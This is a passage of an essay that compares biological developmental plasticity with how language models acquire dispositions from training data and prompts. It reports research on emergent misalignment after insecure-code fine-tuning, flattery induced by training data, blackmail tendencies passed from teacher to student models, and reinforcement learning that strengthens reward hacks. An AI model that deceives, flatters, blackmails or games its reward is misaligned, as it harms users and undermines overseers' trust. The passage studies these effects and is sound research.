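Suppose the prompt implies a value of 0.8, the wave from training implies −0.4, and the network outputs 0.6. The squared errors are 0.04 and 1.00, so S = 1.00/1.04, or about 0.96, and the network is relying on the prompt. If it outputs −0.3, the squared errors are 1.21 and 0.01, so S is about 0.01 and the network is relying on its weights.

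Ku and colleagues trained 819 small, four-layer networks, three for each combination of settings, for 50,000 steps each. In both tasks, networks relied on their weights when the environment was almost perfectly stable, and on the prompt when it was volatile and the cues were reliable. For Omniglot, cue reliability influenced the result most whenever α was below 0.95.

A short calculation shows why a little instability matters so much. If a network learned a character's label k steps ago, the chance that the label is still right is

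$$\frac{1 + \alpha^k}{2}$$

With α = 0.9, a label learned ten steps ago is right only 67% of the time, so a prompt that is right 90% of the time is more reliable. The stored label is more reliable than that prompt when α = 1, because it is always right.

The Omniglot results differed from biology in one case, where the labels never changed and the prompt was always right, yet the networks kept relying on the prompt. In an organism, a plastic response lowers fitness by some amount c, so following a perfect cue gives a fitness of 1 − c, while a fixed trait gives 1. The fixed trait therefore does better however small c is. Ku and colleagues suggest that relying on the prompt may carry almost no penalty for a transformer, or that memorising the labels may be too hard to learn.

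To test whether ease of learning mattered, Ku and colleagues added up a network's loss over training in environments where only one strategy could work. Using the prompt gave a lower total loss for Omniglot, which needs only a matching rule, while using the weights gave a lower total for the wave. In each task, networks started with the strategy that was easier to learn. With stable Omniglot labels, they began by copying from the prompt and gradually came to rely on their weights, a shift Ku and colleagues compare to genetic assimilation. In the wave task at α = 0.8, they began with their weights and learned to use the prompt later.

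For Omniglot, cutting the number of characters from 1,623 to 100 made memorising easier and reversed the order. The network first relied on its weights (S below 0.2) and later switched to the prompt, although α was 0.999. This late switch looks like the opposite of assimilation, but each label still flips about 25 times in 50,000 steps at that setting, so a network that updates its weights slowly would often remember an outdated label.

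These experiments support a comparison of function. Ku and colleagues don't claim that networks and organisms use the same mechanisms, and their tasks are far simpler than language. The principle also fits the results on emergent misalignment, although those experiments weren't designed to test it. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions after fine-tuning on insecure code alone, but Dubiński and colleagues found almost none after mixing in ordinary conversations. In the mixture, the coding format was a reliable cue to when the bad behaviour was called for, whereas insecure code alone provided no contrasting examples.

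### A reaction norm for a model

Under Wang's mapping, the horizontal axis of a model's reaction norm is a property of the training data, and the vertical axis is a disposition. Each point needs a separately trained model, just as each point for *Daphnia* needs separately raised animals. In the table's invented example, two pretrained models, A and B, go through the same fine-tuning, except that a varying share of the example responses flatter the user. The other columns show how often each model flatters afterwards, calculated with the same formula as for neckteeth. The maximum rate is 60% for both models. Model A reaches half that rate when 10% of the example responses flatter the user (s = 3%), and model B when 40% do (s = 10%).

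| Flattering examples in the data | Model A flatters | Model B flatters |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2% | 1% |
| 5% | 10% | 2% |
| 10% | 30% | 3% |
| 20% | 58% | 7% |
| 40% | 60% | 30% |
| 80% | 60% | 59% |

When 20% of the data is flattering, one model flatters eight times as often as the other. A developer who tested only the extremes would wrongly conclude that the models respond to flattering data in the same way. For model A, cutting the share from 80% to 40% would not reduce flattery, but cutting it from 10% to 5% would reduce it by two thirds.

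Published experiments usually measure only a few points on such a curve. Dubiński and colleagues came close to measuring a full curve when they varied the share of insecure code in GPT-4o's fine-tuning data. With a coding instruction in the prompt, most of the rise in misalignment occurred at shares up to 20%, and without the instruction misalignment barely rose. A full reaction norm for this disposition would therefore be a surface, with the training data on one axis and the prompt on another, combining Wang's mapping with Ku's.

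### Watching structure form

Developmental biologists also study how an embryo's parts take shape. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes a counterpart for neural networks. Developmental interpretability studies how a model's internal mechanisms form, compete and stabilise during training, whereas mechanistic interpretability works out how the finished model uses them to compute its answers. The review cites a study of 34 transformers in which every model with more than one layer abruptly became better at using its context after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. At the same point, the models formed induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it.

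Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, tried to make this history visible in a language model with 3 million weights and 16 attention heads. They treated each piece of text as a cell. For each piece, they calculated how slight disturbances to each head affect the prediction of the next token. The resulting 16 numbers correspond to a cell's gene activity. A standard algorithm for drawing high-dimensional data then placed pieces of text with similar numbers close together on a flat map.

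The map of the finished model looks like a long snake with stripes, each holding one kind of token, such as word endings or numbers. At step 900 of 50,000, the snake was thin and had few stripes. It thickened as the induction heads formed, because text with repeated phrases separated from the rest. A "fin" of spaces and line breaks grew out of its lower back. The team traced the fin to a previously unnoticed structure that counts spacing tokens.

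Such maps can distort distances, so the team relied only on large-scale features that it could check against the original numbers. Three more models with different starting weights and data order developed in much the same way. The models shared an architecture and a training distribution, so either could explain the similarity. Separating the two would require training on different data.

Researchers can also track dispositions through training, though Wang, Baker and colleagues did not measure them. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* tracked character traits in Olmo 3.

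## Where does the comparison with developmental plasticity break down?

Researchers can draw a reaction norm for a neural network as easily as for a water flea, because it requires only a starting point, a range of inputs and a measured trait. But most of biologists' explanations for why organisms respond to their surroundings as they do don't apply to networks, and using them anyway leads to wrong predictions about a network's training data.

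The word "plasticity" causes confusion because the two fields use it differently. Fawcett and Frankenhuis (2015), in *Adaptive explanations for sensitive windows in development*, use it for how strongly experience during development affects an organism's traits. In machine learning, it usually means a network's ability to go on learning from new data. A network could have little plasticity in the second sense and plenty in the first. After trillions of tokens, a model might be slow to learn Vietnamese, while a few thousand flattering examples could still change how it treats every user. Ji and colleagues even found that more pretraining made fine-tuned behaviour easier to reverse. Bad data may therefore still change the dispositions of a model that is reported to have "lost plasticity".

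### Responses that selection shaped

Soapberry bugs respond to a cue only where responding benefited their ancestors. In Oklahoma, the ratio of males to females varies unpredictably between generations, and males adjust how much they guard their mates to the ratio they have encountered. In Florida, the ratio is steadier. Fawcett and Frankenhuis cite a study in which Florida males guarded their mates a fixed amount and could not adjust even when researchers exposed them to varying ratios in the laboratory.

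A model's response to fine-tuning data has no such history. Training lowers the loss on the examples at hand, and GPT-4o had no ancestors that did better or worse depending on how they reacted to insecure code. When a cue reliably triggers an elaborate set of changes in an organism, biologists have good reason to ask what the changes are for. That question would mislead researchers studying emergent misalignment. The model gains nothing by giving malicious answers about other subjects, because the loss doesn't measure those answers.

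Pretraining shapes how a model responds to a prompt. Working out who probably wrote a passage, and when, helps the model predict the next word, so it is useful for it to react to outdated bird names in a prompt. The lasting nineteenth-century manner it adopts on every subject after being trained on those names is a by-product.

Organisms also respond badly to cues that their ancestors never met. Pesticides can trigger *Daphnia*'s defences when no predator is present (Nagano and Doi, 2020, *Ecological and evolutionary factors of intraspecific variation in inducible defenses*). Fish, turtles and seabirds eat plastic waste that looks and moves like their prey, which *Comparative cognition for conservationists* gives as an example of an evolutionary trap. Emergent misalignment resembles these traps more than it resembles the helmet. But a trap is a response that worked in the environment where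 it evolved, so the analogy predicts trouble only with unfamiliar cues. *Increased adaptive potential in novel environments can be predicted from genetic variance* states that, in general, plasticity helps with familiar variation and should become harmful in new environments. Networks can get worse even when the data are familiar, as the models of Ibrahim and colleagues did after training on ordinary conversations in a warmer style, which made them less accurate.

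The word "adaptive" fits some artificial networks. *Born to Learn* (Soltoggio, Stanley and Risi, 2017) reviews experiments in which simulated evolution selects the rules by which a network's connections change with experience. Language models instead learn by gradient descent, with settings that people choose.

### Can pretraining stand in for evolution?

Defenders of the comparison can answer that pretraining supplies the evolutionary history that networks otherwise lack. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, argues that most animal behaviour comes from the genome rather than from clever learning. Deer mice reared by foster mothers of another species still dig burrows like those of their biological parents. By contrast, developers trained one network to answer questions about images on more than 10 million labelled examples. To receive as many in a year, a child would need one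 every three seconds, day and night. Zador concludes that training a network does the work of both evolution and learning, and that "supervised evolution" would be about as accurate, or inaccurate, a name for it as "supervised learning".

Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020), in *Direct-fit to nature*, defend the comparison differently, arguing that evolution, brains and artificial networks all work by "direct fit", which means adjusting many parameters to fit many samples without trying to find the underlying rules. They trained a network with about 180,000 weights on 10,000 points from a sine wave, all between −5 and 5. It predicted new points in that range almost perfectly but failed outside it, in tests that extended to −15 and 15. They liken this to an organism that dies when it is moved out of its niche. They also think that brains receive far richer input than psychologists used to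 assume, which gives learning a larger role than Zador allows. They agree, however, that the genome may constrain learning strongly.

Direct fit explains why behaviour outside the training range is unreliable, but not how that behaviour goes wrong. The sine network's predictions outside its training range followed no clear rule. GPT-4o became malicious on many subjects at once, which suggests it was reusing something it had already learned.

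Zador also describes a limit that makes pretraining a poor match for evolution. The human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with at least 1,000 connections each, and naming the target of one connection takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits. A full wiring diagram would need

$$10^{11} \times 10^{3} \times 37 \approx 3.7 \times 10^{15}\ \text{bits}$$

The human genome has 3 billion letters of two bits each, or 6 × 10⁹ bits, which is about 600,000 times too few to specify every connection in the brain. Evolution can therefore pass on only general rules for wiring a brain, and Zador suggests that this "genomic bottleneck" favours rules that generalise well. Fine-tuning has no such bottleneck, because it starts from all the weights of the pretrained model. Seven billion weights at 16 bits each come to 1.1 × 10¹¹ bits, about 19 times the capacity of the genome.

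Pretraining differs from evolution because it gives a network specific content, not just broad predispositions, before fine-tuning begins. For example, the model that Betley and colleagues studied drew on *Terminator* plots it had already learned.

Evolution can also draw on cryptic genetic variation, which consists of mutations that accumulate because they have no visible effect in the usual environment. A drastic change of environment exposes these mutations, as heat exposed differences among Waddington's flies, and selection can then act on them. In *Computational Modelling of Plasticity-Led Evolution*, Ng and Kinjo see no counterpart in neural networks, because developers tend to eliminate weights that don't improve performance.

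That reason applies better to small networks than to large language models, which can contain much that their ordinary behaviour doesn't show. The networks that D'Amour and colleagues trained from different random seeds somewhat resemble carriers of cryptic variation, since they performed alike on ordinary tests but differently under unusual conditions. Unlike Waddington's flies, however, they don't form a breeding population. A developer who trains one large model has no others to select from, so a new environment reveals how that model behaves but leads to no improvement.

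### Traits that pass without a genome

Changing a model's teacher is a little like giving a deer mouse a foster mother, but the outcome can be the opposite. The mouse still digs the type of burrow its ancestry predicts, whereas in Google DeepMind's experiments with Gemini, the student's tendencies to doubt the date and blackmail people depended on its teacher. In Conmy's experiment, an Nvidia model learned to blackmail from a Google model, so an auditor who relied on ancestry would have missed the student.

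Animals don't inherit only through genes. In the cichlid fish *Simochromis pleurospilus*, mothers adjust their investment in eggs to the food they found as juveniles, according to Fawcett and Frankenhuis. But this influence still runs from parent to offspring, whereas a trait can pass from one model to another, even an unrelated one, that trains on text the first model wrote.

Tang and Yen call such transfer "imprinting", a term from animal behaviour. A newly hatched gosling becomes attached to the first suitable moving object it sees, and *Learning as the unifying mechanism of psychedelic action* lists imprinting as an example of learning in a critical period. The gosling learns whom to follow, whereas Tang and Yen's students acquired their teachers' way of weighing harm against results, and they did so after pretraining was over. The comparison with animals would therefore wrongly suggest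 that a developer needs to worry about the source of the data only at the start of training.

### Brakes and wear

Hubel and Wiesel's kittens stopped being sensitive to having an eye closed at about three months of age. Cells and molecules control when such sensitive periods begin and end. According to *Glial regulation of critical period plasticity*, the period in the visual cortex begins when certain fast-acting inhibitory neurons mature. Researchers can start it early with benzodiazepines, drugs that strengthen inhibition, or delay it indefinitely by deleting *Gad65*, the gene for an enzyme that makes the inhibitory transmitter GABA.

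Later, dense meshes of proteins and sugar chains called perineuronal nets form around some neurons, enclosing the cell body and the connections on it. Carulli and Verhaagen (2021), in *An Extracellular Perspective on CNS Maturation*, describe them as a brake on plasticity, because disrupting them in adult animals brings back the plasticity of the critical period. *Regulating Critical Period Plasticity* lists other brakes, including a protein called Lynx1 and signals from myelin, the insulation around nerve fibres. Inhibition's role in ending the critical period is less certain than its role in starting it, according to *The Role of GABAergic Inhibition in Ocular Dominance Plasticity*.

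A neural network has no equivalent of the biological brakes on plasticity. Its weights stop changing when developers stop training it and start changing again when anyone resumes. During training, developers use a schedule to set the learning rate, which controls how far each example moves the weights.

The difference matters because animals generally have a reason to become less open with age. In a fairly stable environment, Fawcett and Frankenhuis expect plasticity to decline as the animal gathers information, since each new cue then reduces its uncertainty by less. Suppose an animal has lived through n days, k of them dangerous, and its estimate of the chance of danger is

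$$\frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

The first dangerous day raises the animal's estimate of danger from 50% to 67%. After 98 days, half of them dangerous, another dangerous day raises it only from 50% to 50.5%. A simple learner with a fixed learning rate of 0.1 moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards each new example, so a dangerous day takes it from 50% to 55% however many examples it has seen. If GPT-4o had followed the animal's rule, the vast amount of text in pretraining should have left it almost unchanged by 6,000 examples of insecure code.

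Networks can still lose the ability to learn, but through wear. *The Kinetics of Training* (2026) treats learning as the growth of new structure on a limited number of free sites, which training on other data gradually uses up. In simplified form, a structure grows when

$$N\,g(c) > D$$

where N is the number of free sites, c is how hard training pushes towards the structure, g(c) is the resulting growth per site, and D is the rate at which the structure breaks down. If D = 10 and g(c) = 0.5, growth needs more than 20 free sites. Pushing hard enough to raise g(c) to 1 lowers the requirement to 10, but with no free sites no push is enough. In this account, ordinary training never frees a site. Researchers have to do it themselves by resetting parts of the network or grafting in others.

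The brake analogy would lead a developer to look for something to remove, but Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues looked inside their networks and found no single cause.

### Does it cost anything to stay plastic?

Evolutionary theory assumes that plasticity has a cost, for instance because organisms must maintain the machinery that detects and interprets cues. Without some cost or limit, it is hard to explain why organisms aren't plastic in every trait. But the cost has been hard to measure. For *Phenotypic Plasticity in Arabidopsis thaliana Is Fitness-Neutral, and Costs Are Lacking* (2026), Shamsid-Deen and Whitney grew 1,008 plants from 21 lines of thale cress with and without competitors, fertiliser and caterpillars. The more plastic lines did not produce more or fewer seeds than the others, and the researchers found no cost of plasticity. They cite a review of 536 estimates that found costs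 of plasticity no more often than costs of developing the same way in every environment.

Such costs could exist and still escape detection. De Lisle and Rowe (2023), in *Condition dependence and the paradox of missing plasticity costs*, show how with a model in which healthier organisms can afford more plasticity. Leaving out the effect of the trait itself, fitness is

$$w = \mu + \beta_R R + C b$$

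where μ is a baseline, R is the organism's condition, b its plasticity, β_R the benefit of good condition and C the effect of plasticity, which is negative if plasticity is costly. Let b = R, β_R = 5 and C = −2. An organism with R = 1 gets 5 − 2 = 3 above the baseline, and one with R = 2 gets 10 − 4 = 6. The more plastic organism does better, so an experimenter who didn't measure condition would conclude that plasticity helps.

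The clearest evidence that prolonged plasticity has drawbacks for organisms comes from mice. *Stability in the Face of Change* describes mice that lack some of the structural brakes on plasticity. Their visual cortex stays open to change well into adulthood, but they are worse at learning associations. The claim that prolonged plasticity has drawbacks for organisms but not for networks rests on a few good cases and a lot of theory.

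A transformer processes its whole prompt whether or not it relies on it, so adapting to the prompt takes almost no extra computation. In one of Ku and colleagues' tasks, networks kept using their prompts even in a perfectly stable environment, where a biologist would expect them to stop. Continued training can overwrite old skills, as Google DeepMind found when training on documents damaged its models' abilities. But merely being capable of further training doesn't cause this damage, which comes from changing the weights.

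### Learning from descriptions

Chemicals from midge larvae make *Daphnia* grow defences against the larvae rather than behave like them. If text worked the same way, documents about AIs that deceive people would teach a model to guard against deception. In experiments by Tice and colleagues, models given such documents late in training behaved worse, though those given them throughout pretraining ended up better after post-training.

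A language model learns from accounts of what other agents do, and fine-tuning or a prompt can lead it to act as one of them. Persona selection is one theory of how this happens. Fleas and kittens don't develop in a comparable way. Children come closer, since they learn from stories and instruction, and Hasson and colleagues stress how much people learn from other people's behaviour. But a child doesn't become a different character when given new instructions, as a model can when its prompt changes.

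A model's ability to portray a character can also produce false evidence of development. Kendiukhov cites studies that told finished language models to play children of various ages. The models' language became more complex as the stated age rose, with a jump between one and two. Plotted on a graph, this would look like a growth curve, but the weights were the same at every "age". The curve would reflect what the models had learned about children, not how the models themselves developed.

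### Choosing the surroundings

Animals partly choose what they experience. Fawcett and Frankenhuis note that animals often sample their environment actively, and that this sampling is itself under selection. A bold animal explores more than a shy one and so meets different cues, which can widen the difference between them. Hasson and colleagues concede that many artificial networks cannot sample or alter their environment, and that brains have no separate phases for training and testing.

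Developers assemble a pretraining corpus in advance. A model inclined to flatter gets the same next page of training text as one inclined to be blunt, so small early differences can't grow by changing the data. That may be one reason the language models in Wang and colleagues' embryology study developed so similarly from different random seeds.

Reinforcement learning restores the loop between behavior and experience, because a model's own attempts become its training data. If the model happens to try a reward hack early and the hack works, training makes the hack more likely, and the model then produces more examples of it. In this respect, reinforcement learning is more like an animal shaping its own experience than like training on a corpus chosen beforehand.

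### Running a life again

Researchers can copy a network, return it to any saved checkpoint and retrain it with a single factor changed. Biologists can rear cloned animals, but they can't return an animal to an earlier stage of development. Hubel and Wiesel, for example, could reopen a kitten's eye but couldn't make the same kitten repeat its first three months. *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators* (2025) uses the term "controlled rearing", from comparative psychology, for training models on specially constructed datasets to test ideas about learning.

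This gives researchers less reason to accept weaker evidence. Models' learning curves can resemble those of children, but *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) warns that this doesn't establish a shared mechanism. It calls for experiments that change the training regime, the order of the data or the architecture and test whether development changes as a theory predicts. The BabyLM challenge, which trains models under limits inspired by childhood, is one example. The personality study by Wang and colleagues instead compared corpora that differed in many ways at once, as field biologists often must when they compare wild populations.

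Early damage was nearly permanent for the kittens, but a developer can completely remove the effects of bad data by going back to a checkpoint from before the model was trained on it. The obstacle is the expense of training again.

### What carries over

The effect of an input depends on the starting point in networks as well as organisms. Nagano and Doi describe some *Daphnia* clones that grow stronger defences when food is plentiful and others that grow weaker ones. When Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on the same bad datasets, the shifts ranged from almost nothing to more than half of the possible increase. In *Activity-Dependent Plasticity in Morphogenetically-Grown Recurrent Networks* (2026), a study of 50,000 artificially grown networks, the settings that governed how connections changed mattered mainly in combination with each network's structure.

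For two models A and B and two amounts of some kind of data, x₁ and x₂, the interaction is

$$I = \big[h_A(x_2) - h_A(x_1)\big] - \big[h_B(x_2) - h_B(x_1)\big]$$

where h is the measured rate of the behaviour. If the starting point and the data acted independently, I would be zero. In the invented flattery example, raising the share of flattering data from 5% to 20% increased flattery by 48 points in model A and 5 points in model B, so I = 43. A statement such as "20% flattering data is dangerous" is therefore incomplete unless it names the model.

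Neural networks also show dose-response curves, though not always with the same shape as those of organisms. *Daphnia*'s defences rise with dose and then level off, whereas GPT-4o's misalignment on some questions was worst at an intermediate share of insecure code. A developer who wants to know how much bad data a model can tolerate therefore needs to test several intermediate doses.
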